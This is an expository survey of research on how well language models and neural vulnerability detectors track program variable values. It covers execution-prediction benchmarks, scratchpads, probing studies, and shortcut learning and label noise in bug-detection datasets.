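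The paper doesn't report whether these models could run code. With an interpreter, a model could solve every StateBench problem exactly by translating the updates into Python and running them, as long as it copied thousands of lines without a mistake. The sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the models worked without one. If so, the results measure how well the models track state on their own, with the help of any intermediate values they wrote out, and not how well they would do with the tools a programming assistant normally has.

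It is less certain how much this difficulty matters for ordinary code. The researchers measured the share of a program's steps at which changing a variable could still affect the final result. The median was 8 percent for constants and reassignment, and about 75 percent for self-reference and swaps. Programs from CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, fell mostly near the two extremes. The researchers conclude that real code often requires the harder kinds of tracking. But the mathematical link between this measure and the levels concerns sequences that grow without limit. A short function can score high simply because each line uses the result of the line before, and a network with enough layers can follow a chain of that length.

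## What language models do with variables

CruxEval, which StateBench's researchers used as a sample of real code, is also a standard test of whether a language model can work out what a program does. It contains 800 generated Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In output prediction, the model receives a function and an input and must predict the return value. In input prediction, it receives the function and a return value and must find an input that produces it. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the functions as simple enough for an undergraduate programmer to solve mentally.

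An agent, meaning a language model with access to tools, can pass this test by running the function and reading off the result. *Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, running as an agent, solved all 1,600 CruxEval tasks, each within five minutes. Because the agent could have run the functions, this score doesn't show whether the model tracks any values itself.

### Predicting outputs without running the code

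The researchers behind *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) switched off tools and code execution, and used longer programs. Their benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. Each case has four questions. The first two ask for the output of the same program on two inputs, one leading to a short run and one to a long run. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the long run, once inside a loop and once just after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

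| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
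| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

"Reasoning" here means text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Without it, the models had to answer immediately, or almost immediately for GPT-5.6 Sol, and their accuracy fell by 33 to 55 points overall. Most of what these models can do with variables therefore depends on intermediate text. Some of the few correct answers without it may also be guesses. Qwen3.8-27B did about equally well on short and long runs but never got a state right, which suggests that a model can guess roughly one output in eight. The benchmark didn't include the newer GPT-6 models that StateBench tested.

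The two output questions use the same source code, but one involves a longer run. In 528 of 2,397 pairs of answers about Python programs, the answer was correct for the short run and wrong for the long one. The reverse happened in 147 pairs. The number of steps may not be the cause, because the inputs for the long runs also lead to different branches and larger numbers.

A correct answer about a long run also doesn't show that the model followed every step. One of the programs counts certain stretches of a text S that consists of zeros and ones. This version of its main loop uses other names and fewer lines, and all three variables start at 0:

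```
for digit in S:
    if digit == '0':
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

The short input, 00110, takes five passes and gives 9. The long input repeats "01" 501 times, which takes 1,002 passes and gives 251,502. After one, two, three and four repetitions, the total is 2, 6, 12 and 20. The total after k repetitions is k(k + 1), and 501 × 502 is 251,502. A model could work through the first four repetitions, which take eight passes, then notice the pattern and skip the rest. It would still need to calculate with values, so knowing the syntax isn't enough, but it wouldn't need to carry a state through 1,002 updates. The question about the state inside the loop is harder to answer this way, because the run stops halfway through a repetition and the answer must include other variables too.

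Other programs have no such pattern, or at least none that the models found. For one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing graphs, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the others got none right.

### Writing the state down

The benefit of intermediate text is not new. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write out a program's state after every line before giving the result. They called this text a scratchpad. One of their test programs looks much like this:

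```
def f(v0):
    v4 = 2
    while v4 > 0:
        v4 -= 1
        v0 *= 2
    return v0
```

For f(6), the scratchpad contains these states, here without the loop tests:

| Line executed | v0 | v4 |
|---|---|---|
| v4 = 2 | 6 | 2 |
| v4 -= 1 | 6 | 1 |
| v0 *= 2 | 12 | 1 |
| v4 -= 1 | 12 | 0 |
| v0 *= 2 | 24 | 0 |

A Transformer that answers directly has to compute 24 from the program's text within its fixed number of layers. With the scratchpad, it only needs to produce one row at a time. For each row, it looks up one line of the program and the old value in the row above, then does one small calculation. A longer program needs more rows, but no row is harder to produce than the others.

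Writing a value down also removes small errors. The count in an LSTM's memory cell slowly drifts, but a model that writes "12" continues from exactly 12, though it can still write the wrong number.

Nye and colleagues trained a model with 137 billion parameters on 400 small generated programs. It then predicted 20 percent of outputs correctly when answering directly and 41.5 percent with a scratchpad. On programs written by people, with 374 training problems, the model solved 10.3 percent of the test problems directly but only 5.1 percent with a scratchpad. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 more programs and recorded their states with a Python interpreter. Training on these recordings raised the scratchpad result to 17.3 percent, and adding two further collections raised it to 26.6 percent. With the additional programs, direct answering fell to 5.1 percent. All these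 figures cover only problems whose states fit into 512 tokens.

A scratchpad also provides more information during training, which could by itself explain the gains. Nye and colleagues tested this on addition by training a model with scratchpads and then training it to answer directly. It did no better than a model trained without scratchpads. At least for addition, then, training on written steps isn't enough, and the model has to write the steps out when it answers.

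### Code world models

*CWM* (2025) introduced Meta's Code World Model, which applies the same idea on a much larger scale. The model is a Transformer with 32 billion parameters, trained partly on recorded executions of more than 120 million Python functions. To save space, it writes two dots for a variable that hasn't changed. In the scratchpad for f(6), the row after the first "v0 *= 2" would give 12 for v0 and two dots for v4, and the model would have to get v4's value, 1, from an earlier row.

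In an experiment with a smaller version of the model, adding execution records to the training data improved value tracking, raising the score on CruxEval's output prediction from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, barely changed, going from 18.6 to 18.4 percent.

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined where the full-size model fails. The model predicted 85.0 percent of CruxEval outputs correctly. String (text) outputs made up 46 percent of the tasks but 73 percent of the mistakes. When Rahmani nested five simple functions that work on numbers, lists and other data types, the model got every program right, though there were only ten programs for each type. With five nested string functions, it got 25 percent right.

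He attributes this to tokenization. The model's vocabulary has a single token for "-.", but in the string "a-.-.b" those characters are split between other tokens. A model that has to cut the string at every "-." therefore looks for a token that isn't in its input.

Rahmani also tested long runs, using programs in which every line rearranges the values of five variables. The model wrote out the state after each line, but its accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 lines. Before each new state, the model also wrote the line it was about to execute, and its first mistake was usually to write a line that didn't come next in the program, rather than to write a wrong value. Every later state was then wrong, even if the model applied that line correctly.

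Rahmani therefore supplied the correct line at every step, so the model had to work out only the states. After 128 lines, it got 90 percent of the final states right. If mistakes were equally likely at every step and never cancelled out, this would mean the model updated all five variables correctly at about 99.9 percent of steps. Rahmani concludes that such models can carry a state over "hundreds of steps", but the longest run he tested was 128 lines.

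So the model tracks values well but loses its place in the program. One possible reason is that some lines are identical, since five variables have only 120 possible orders and the program has 128 lines. If the model finds the next line by searching for the text of the current one and copying what follows, it may continue from the wrong copy of a repeated line. Rahmani didn't test this explanation, but it would be easy to test with programs in which every line is unique.

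A model can also learn to track variables without writing out every intermediate state. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a debugger, a tool that pauses a program at a chosen line and shows its variables. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state with more than 90 percent accuracy, including when it jumped to a chosen line without writing the states in between. Some of its tracking must therefore happen internally, but the accuracy figure doesn't separate jumps over two lines from jumps over fifty. On CruxEval, the model predicted 83.2 percent of outputs and 66.5 percent of inputs correctly.

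### Syntax first, values later

To find out what a model computes internally, researchers often train small classifiers, called probes, to read a particular fact from the model's activity. For *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard trained a Transformer with 350 million parameters on programs for a simple robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each training text contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final one, but it never included the states in between.

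The model first learned what programs look like. For the first half of training, it mostly repeated itself. In the next quarter, its programs became varied and much more similar to the training programs, but the share that were correct rose only from 10 to 25 percent. In the last quarter, it rose to more than 90 percent.

Probes were then trained to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle, after each command the model wrote. Their accuracy rose with the share of correct programs. But a probe with enough capacity could do the tracking itself. Even if the model's activity contained only a list of the commands so far, the probe could learn what each command does and work out where the robot is.

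Jin and Rinard controlled for this by changing what the commands mean while leaving the model alone. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In another, all five commands mean something else, so that "turn right", for example, moves the robot forward. They calculated where the robot would be under the new rules and trained new probes to read those states from the same activity. If the activity were only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones. These are the accuracies in percent:

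| Probe | Original rules | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the model's activity does favour the true rules. The evidence for this is the difference between the columns, not the high accuracies. The largest probe got 76.1 percent even under rules that the model had never encountered, so the probe must have computed much of the answer itself. The programs also had no branches, loops or numeric variables, and the model received the final grids before it wrote anything.

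Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for why syntax comes first. To find a variable's value, attention has to pick out the token that holds it. During training, the signal that adjusts the attention score of token i is:

```
∂L/∂s_i = A_i (g_i − Σ_k A_k g_k)
```

The training signal that adjusts a token's attention score depends on how more attention to that token would change the model's error. It is also proportional to the share of attention the token already receives. Early in training, attention goes mostly to frequent tokens such as equals signs and semicolons, because these help the model predict the layout. If an equals sign scores 5 points higher than the correct variable, the variable receives less than 1 percent of the attention, and the signal that would correct this is proportionally weak.

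In a small Transformer trained on assignments and additions, attention did stay on such symbols at first, then moved quite suddenly to the variables as accuracy jumped. The explanation also suggests another reason why written steps help. The model has to predict each written value, so a failed look-up immediately produces its own error instead of only weakly affecting the error in the final answer. It is less clear how well this carries over to large models, but both experiments suggest that a network that has learned only the syntax may simply need more training.

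### Gathering at the question

A model could find a variable's value in two ways. It could update a record of all variables as it reads, as an LSTM must, or it could search the text when it needs a value. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated which method language models use. Instead of programs, they used English texts about seven boxes, each of which works like a variable that holds a list. A text gives the boxes' initial contents, lists instructions to put an object into a box, remove one or move one, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

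Most of their experiments used CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model trained heavily on code. They applied two kinds of probe at the last word of the text. Probes for the whole state had to give the location of every object, and were right less than 30 percent of the time for objects that the text mentioned. Probes for the box in question only had to tell whether an object was in it, and were right nearly 90 percent of the time. The second task is easier to guess, with a chance rate of 50 percent compared with about 12 percent for the first, but the gap remains large after allowing for this.

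Tang and colleagues also looked for updated contents at the instructions themselves, in case the model kept its record there, but found none that the probes could read. If the model instead applied the instructions one by one in successive layers once it reached the question, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers, but they weren't. The model apparently gathers all the relevant instructions at once when it reaches the question.

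For "put", the model gathers a box's objects much as a memory network looks up stored items. Some attention heads link each object to the number of its box. At the end of the text, other heads find the box number in the question, locate the objects linked to it, and copy them into the answer. *Assign and Add* (2026) similarly notes that Transformers often find a variable's value with an induction head, a circuit that looks up an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it.

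The model's method for handling removal is more fragile. The model marks a removed object with a kind of tag that makes the object less likely to appear in the answer. Probes detected this tag at both the object's name and the box number, so the model seems to represent which box the object left. But when Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the box number, the answers didn't change. When they erased it at the object's name, the removed object reappeared in the answer. The tag that affects the answer is therefore tied only to the object, so it suppresses that object in every box.

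In the standard test this causes no mistakes, because each object exists only once. In Python, a case where it would matter looks like this:

```
box0 = ["pill"]
box3 = ["jar", "pill"]
box0.remove("pill")
print(box3)
```

The correct output still contains both the jar and the pill, but a global tag would remove the pill from box3 as well. Tang and colleagues predicted this failure and two others, and then tested them with English texts. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out, in percent:

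| Case | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction removes the object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84 | 49 |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object and one loses it | 56 | 27 |
| The object leaves one box and later enters another | 62 | 1 |

Erasing the tag repaired between 59 and 74 percent of the failures in the first two cases. It helped less in the third, where a model also has to track that the object was returned after it was removed. The larger model almost never failed in the third case, so it must track this order somehow. Both models are old, and nobody has shown that current models use the same tag.

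### When late gathering counts as tracking

Tang and colleagues' finding doesn't necessarily support the 2017 claim. A model that never updates a record doesn't keep track of changes in the ordinary sense, but working out which value a variable holds at a given line doesn't require a running record. A programmer who starts at `buf[i] = 'H'` and searches upwards for the latest assignment to `i` finds the right value while ignoring most of the program. This is often more sensible than keeping a record, because a reader rarely needs every variable.

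A model tracks a variable's value if its answer depends on the right updates. It can gather the information late, as long as it uses the variable's last assignment before the line in question and ignores assignments to other variables. The removal tag doesn't meet this standard. It gives the right answers on the usual test only because the test never requires the model to connect a removal with a particular box.

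Late gathering is also more limited than a running record when a program swaps values. Put and remove instructions name the objects they affect, so a model can collect them in parallel. A swap such as "a, b = b, a" doesn't name the values it moves, so a model that waits until the end has to work through the whole chain of swaps in its remaining layers. This fits StateBench's finding that language models handle reassignment much better than swaps, and a scratchpad should help most in such cases.

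### What a probe can show

The difference between the two tags illustrates that a probe can find information the model doesn't use, at least not in the place or form in which the probe finds it.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, used short Python programs with one-digit answers to measure the gap between when a probe can read the answer and when the model can use it. At each layer, they checked whether a linear probe could read the answer. They then copied the model's activity at the last token into a second run, whose prompt contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model produced the right digit, it could use the information in the copied activity. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this happened on average 10.7 layers after the probe first succeeded, more than a third of the model's depth. The probe could read the answer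 at about the same depth whether the same calculation was written as a loop or as separate lines. The two forms differed after that, in how the answer became usable to the model.

A probe may also succeed for trivial reasons. If a program contains three numbers and one of them is the right answer, a probe that detects which numbers are present can guess correctly a third of the time. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses this guessing rate as its baseline in testing whether a probe can find the right value when the model's own answer is wrong.

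For real Python functions, the probes did about three times as well as guessing among all ten possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as guessing among the values present in the program, which is no reliable improvement. In texts about boxes, probes read an object's starting place (54 to 87 percent) far better than its final place (at most 29 percent). This fits the account of late gathering, because the starting place is in the text, while the model has to work out the current one.

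These results don't rule out that the models compute values. The four models tested on real functions answered correctly in 70 to 75 percent of cases, and the probes' failure concerns the cases they got wrong. In a separate test on programs designed to require computing the right value, probes found that value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the baseline when the model answered wrongly. But the probes never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers, and those scores often ranked the right value second.

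Such cases don't prove that a model knows the answer but fails to express it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example of why. Suppose a model must answer 0 or 1. Its score for 0 is always 0, and its score for 1 is −1 when 1 is correct and −2 when it isn't, so the model always answers 0. A probe could read the right answer perfectly, but anyone could also read it from the two scores, so no information is lost on the way to the output.

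### Recognising what a variable is for

Someone reading a program can often tell what role a variable plays without knowing its value. In "if x < min: min = x", the variable min holds the smallest number so far. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent such roles, using eleven from research on how people understand programs. A "stepper", for example, goes through a predictable series of values, while a "gatherer" accumulates values such as a running total. Both may change by addition, so a plus sign alone doesn't distinguish them.

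Researchers automatically labelled variables by role in almost 127,000 files of real code and trained probes on five models. The probes recovered the roles with an average precision of 0.90, where uninformative scores would give 0.50. Giving the variables neutral names hardly changed the results, so the probes weren't just reacting to names like "total" or "min".

In a harder test, Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent for a classifier that used only the characters of the code. But when the probes gave a yes-or-no answer for each program separately, they still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 percent of the edited variables. The edits lowered the probes' scores, but usually not enough to change the answer, because the remaining code still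 looked typical of the old role.

Vasson and colleagues also steered the models' activity towards particular roles while the models wrote programs. This sometimes worked. In one case, a model that had written only "return 0" produced a working search for the most frequent item in a list. More often the role changed but the program stopped working, as when a check that one string contains another became a check that the two are equal. When only programs that passed their tests are counted, steering towards a role had no clear advantage over steering in a random direction.

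## What bug detectors trained on real code rely on

The probes for variable roles often gave the same prediction after an edit because the remaining code still looked typical. A bug detector trained on real software can fail in the same way. Most such detectors look for vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker can exploit, and classify one function at a time as "vulnerable" or "safe".

### A detector from 2018

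In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, Russell, Kim and colleagues (2018) collected more than 12 million C and C++ functions from GitHub, the Debian Linux distribution and the Juliet suite. They removed duplicates strictly, leaving only about one function in ten.

They then reduced the code to a vocabulary of 156 tokens. They kept C's keywords and operators, split whole numbers into digits, and replaced all variable names with placeholders. The overrun example would look roughly like this:

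```
int NAME = 7 0 ;
char NAME [ 5 3 ] ;
NAME [ NAME ] = CHARACTER ;
```

The numbers survive, but their connection to the names doesn't. Take a program with two possible indices:

```
int i = 70;
int j = 50;
char buf[53];
buf[i] = 'H';
```

Writing to `buf[j]` instead would make the program safe but leave the reduced text unchanged, so a network given only that text cannot tell the two programs apart, however long it trains.

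Nobody knew which of the real functions were faulty, so Russell and colleagues labelled them using three static analysers, Clang, Cppcheck and Flawfinder. Security researchers reviewed the tools' 390 kinds of warning and judged that 149 indicated a vulnerability. About 6.8 percent of the real functions had such a warning, and more than half of these warnings concerned writes or reads outside a buffer. The network therefore learned to predict the analysers' warnings, which are an unreliable guide to actual faults. On the Juliet programs, whose true labels are known, Clang had an F1 score of 45 percent and Cppcheck 5 percent.

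The best detector on real code used a wider version of Kim's CNN, with 13 numbers per token and 512 filters for windows of nine tokens. A random forest, a large group of decision trees that vote, then classifies the function from each filter's strongest response. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

| Detector | Debian and GitHub | Juliet |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts with a random forest | 49.8 | 78.6 |
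| RNN with a random forest | 55.2 | 81.3 |
| CNN with a random forest | 56.6 | 82.4 |

The first row, for the classifier that used token counts, is the most informative. Token counts contain no order, so they can't show which number is the index and which is the array's length. The classifier relied on signs of a function's length and complexity, and on combinations of calls that programmers often misuse, such as malloc and memcpy. A detector that flagged every function would have an F1 score of about 12 percent on the real code, so counting tokens accounts for most of the CNN's lead over that baseline.

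### Retests on other code

Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, retrained four published detectors on real code. They built one collection from security fixes in the browser Chromium and in Debian's Linux kernel, and took a second from the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. The "reported" scores below come from the detectors' original papers, and the last row follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each collection. All are F1 scores in percent:

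| Detector | Reported | Chromium and Debian | FFmpeg and QEMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 84.0 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| VulDeePecker | 85.4 | 15.7 | 35.2 |
| SySeVR | 85.2 | 30.3 | 56.0 |
| Devign | 73.3 | 29.9 | 57.2 |
| Flagging every function | – | 16.8 | 62.1 |

On Chromium and Debian, two of the four detectors did slightly worse than a rule that flags everything. On FFmpeg and QEMU, all four did. (Devign's score is uncertain because its code wasn't public, so Chakraborty and colleagues had to rebuild it.)

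Duplicate samples help explain the original scores. VulDeePecker and SySeVR replace names with generic labels and cut programs down to the lines around a suspicious operation, which can make different pieces of code identical. After this preparation, more than 60 percent of the samples in their original collections were duplicates, so a network could memorise samples in training and then be tested on the same ones.

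A retest like this shows that a detector depends on something specific to its old data, but not whether that something is values or other features. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore also estimated which tokens influenced individual verdicts. In one function that Russell and colleagues' detector had correctly flagged, the most influential tokens were in the opening lines, well away from the faulty calls.

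### Scores that a perfect detector couldn't reach

Wrong labels make high scores even harder to interpret. The usual method labels a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But fixing one function often requires changes to others, for example when all of its callers must now pass the size of a buffer.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable in each of three popular collections. Only 39 of those from BigVul were actually vulnerable, as were 47 from Devign's collection and 65 from the newer DiverseVul. Experts don't agree closely on such counts, and other samples from Devign's collection gave 24 and 68 percent.

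If 39 percent of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are correct and all of its "safe" labels are, a detector that found every real fault and raised no false alarms would have an F1 score of 56 percent. The language model StarCoder2 scored 68 percent on BigVul, and the best published detector scored 96 percent. To score that high, a detector must also reproduce some of the wrong labels, which it can't do by tracking values correctly.

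Risse and colleagues showed how easily a shortcut can score well on some datasets. They trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, which took half an hour on a laptop. It had an F1 score of 86 percent on BigVul. On Devign's collection it was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best network and 52 percent for always answering "safe". On DiverseVul, its F1 score was only 11 percent, about the same as flagging everything, while the best network scored 48 percent. That network must have used more than word counts, but it may have relied on typical sequences of tokens rather than on values.

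Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, tried to remove these problems with a new collection, PrimeVul. They labelled a function vulnerable only if a fix had changed that function alone, or if the public description of the fault pointed to it. They also removed duplicates and tested only on code newer than the training code. StarCoder2, trained on BigVul, scored 3.1 percent on PrimeVul, where flagging every function would score 5.2 percent. Training on PrimeVul raised the score to 18.1 percent. With its threshold set to flag at most 0.5 percent of the safe functions, the model missed 90 percent of the vulnerable ones.

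### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

A detector that tracks data values should give the same result when an edit changes a function's text but not its behavior. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six Transformers this way. Their edits included changing names, adding comments, inserting code that never runs, and adding calls to a new function that has no effect.

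On Devign's collection, the models' average accuracy was 65.7 percent before the edits and 2.5 points lower after them. The drop was much larger for some combinations of model and edit. A call to an added function lowered one model's accuracy by 18 points. Training on functions with the same edit recovered about 69 percent of the average loss, but training on a different edit made the loss slightly larger. The models had apparently learned to ignore one particular change rather than to base their predictions on what the code does.

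However, passing this test is weak evidence that a detector tracks values. A detector that flags every function containing memcpy would give the same verdicts after these edits without using any values. Failing the test is informative, but the average loss here was small.

### Faulty functions and their repairs

A vulnerable function and its repaired version make a better test, because they look similar but need different verdicts. Here is a simple repaired function:

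```
void put(char *buf, int len, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i >= len) return;
    buf[i] = 'H';
}
```

Without its second line, the function can write outside the buffer. The versions with and without that line form a minimal pair, and a detector that ignores the difference within such pairs is right half the time.

Risse and Böhme collected about 13,000 such pairs from FFmpeg and QEMU in a dataset called VulnPatchPairs. The six models, trained in the usual way, averaged 43.4 percent accuracy on it. Because this is below 50 percent, they must have got both members of a pair wrong more often than they got both right.

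Function length may explain this. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) found that the repaired version was longer in 87.5 percent of the pairs in their own collection. A detector that has learned to associate long, complicated functions with faults would tend to flag the repaired version.

Training on pairs raised the average to 59.8 percent, but wrong labels may keep even a perfect detector well below 100 percent. Ding and colleagues checked a sample from VulnPatchPairs and found only 36 percent of the "vulnerable" labels correct. If neither version is faulty in the remaining pairs, a perfect detector would call both safe, match only one of the two labels, and score 68 percent overall.

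The improvement still doesn't show that the models compare values. A repair often adds a recognisable line, such as the check in `put`, and a network can learn that functions with such lines are usually safe. A network that relied on this pattern would miss a check with the wrong limit. Pairs in which the repair changes only a number, such as an array's length from 53 to 71, would test much more directly whether the models compare values.

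### Values outside the function

The function `put` also illustrates a problem with nearly all these tests. Without its check, it is dangerous only if a caller passes it a bad index, which can't happen if every caller checks the index first. The text of `put` contains neither the index's value nor the buffer's length.

Risse and colleagues investigated how common this is. Of the 300 functions they had checked, 151 were actually vulnerable, and confirming the fault always required information from outside the function, usually the behaviour of another function or the value of an argument. For example, one function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite divides by an argument called num_splits and crashes if a caller passes zero. The researchers also tried to invent plausible surrounding programs that would make 90 functions labelled safe vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of them.

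For most of these functions, even a perfect value tracker could not determine for certain whether there is a bug. For example, it could determine only that the TensorFlow function fails if num_splits can be zero. Scores on such collections, high or low, are therefore poor evidence of whether networks can track values.

The standard is strict, since an experienced reviewer would suspect an unchecked divisor without seeing the callers. A network can also learn how often missing checks turn out to be faults. This helps decide which functions to inspect first, but it is a judgement about how programmers usually write code and doesn't require knowing what any variable holds.

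### What data-flow information adds

Some detectors receive data flow directly instead of inferring it from the text. In Chakraborty and colleagues' retest on Chromium and Debian, Devign, which works on a graph with data-flow edges, scored about twice as high as Russell and colleagues' token-based CNN. SySeVR, which selects lines connected by data flow, did as well as Devign. But VulDeePecker, which selects lines in a similar way, did no better than the CNN.

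Chakraborty and colleagues' own detector, ReVeal, scored highest, with 41.3 percent. It uses a graph network, like those for compiler analyses, on a graph that combines syntax, control flow and data flow. When they stopped neighbouring nodes from passing messages, so that the network only added up separate fragments of code, the score fell only to 39.1 percent. On FFmpeg and QEMU, passing messages changed the F1 score by less than a percentage point but raised accuracy from 53.9 to 62.5 percent, mainly by reducing false alarms.

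*Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) makes a stronger case for data flow. It presents DeepDFA, a network that passes messages the way a compiler's data-flow analysis does. DeepDFA trained in nine minutes and needed only 50 vulnerable examples to reach its best performance. It also found bugs in real programs from the DBGBench collection, where the Transformers LineVul and UniXcoder found none. Adding DeepDFA to the best existing models improved them.

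DeepDFA scores 96 percent on BigVul, but word counts alone reach 86, so its success outside its training dataset is better evidence. That success suggests that information about data flow helps a network generalise, although following data flow is only part of tracking values.

### Language models and repaired functions

Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on pairs from PrimeVul and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. It classified both versions correctly in 12.9 percent of pairs. Random guessing would get both right in 25 percent of pairs, so they concluded that GPT-4 did no better than chance.

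That comparison is too harsh. Suppose a detector flags any function with probability p, regardless of its content. Then:

```
both versions right      =  p (1 − p)
both versions backwards  =  p (1 − p)
```

Flipping a coin for each version would label both correctly in a quarter of the pairs and swap the two labels in another quarter. GPT-4 swapped the labels in 8.3 percent of pairs, 4.6 points fewer than it got right. It therefore did respond to some repairs, although in most pairs it gave both versions the same label.

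Cichoń and Dmitruk used this difference to evaluate 68 newer models in 2026. The models received the text of one function at a time, and most could write up to 32,768 tokens before the answer ended. These are results for four of them on 1,000 pairs, in percent:

| Model | Both right | Backwards | Both flagged | Both cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 3.7 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 66.7 |
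| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 11.2 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 1.9 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 67.2 |

The F1 score here mostly reflects how readily a model labels code vulnerable. GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 score but the fewest correct pairs. It flagged both versions as vulnerable in 82 percent of pairs, and flagging everything would give an F1 score of 66.7 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.2's.

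When models treated the two versions differently, the larger ones were much more likely to be right. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in about nine out of ten such cases, compared with about two out of three for the small Qwen3-8B. But Opus treated the versions differently in only a fifth of all pairs. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between correct and reversed pairs was too small to distinguish from zero.

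The study didn't include Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models that StateBench tested. The highest achievable score is unknown, because nobody measured how well people do on these pairs and some pairs can't be decided from the function alone. The published pairs may also have been in the models' training data.

Cichoń and Dmitruk then looked for signs of the repair in the models' internal activity. When the two versions in a pair were almost the same length, a probe scored the faulty version higher 78 percent of the time in the median model. A classifier using weighted word counts did so 64 percent of the time. But in the 125 pairs where the repair had made the function shorter, the probe's accuracy fell to about 55 percent. The probe was therefore mostly detecting code that repairs tend to add, which a model can recognise without comparing numbers.

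A model can detect bugs considerably better as part of a larger system. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system in which several models work together, first writing down what the code is supposed to guarantee and then checking the function against it. The system judged 64 percent of 435 PrimeVul pairs correctly. The best result they found on any published set of pairs for a single model without special training was about 22 percent. The written guarantees may supply some of the assumptions that the function's text leaves out.

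An agent with access to a whole project can read the callers, compile the program and run it with a sanitizer, a tool that reports out-of-bounds writes as they happen. Cichoń and Dmitruk took 1,408 of their pairs from faults that an automated testing service had found by running programs on many inputs, so their scores for isolated functions are weak evidence of how many faults such an agent could find. If the agent finds an overrun this way, the sanitizer compared the index with the buffer's length. The model may have had to reason about values to choose the input, or it may simply have tried many inputs.
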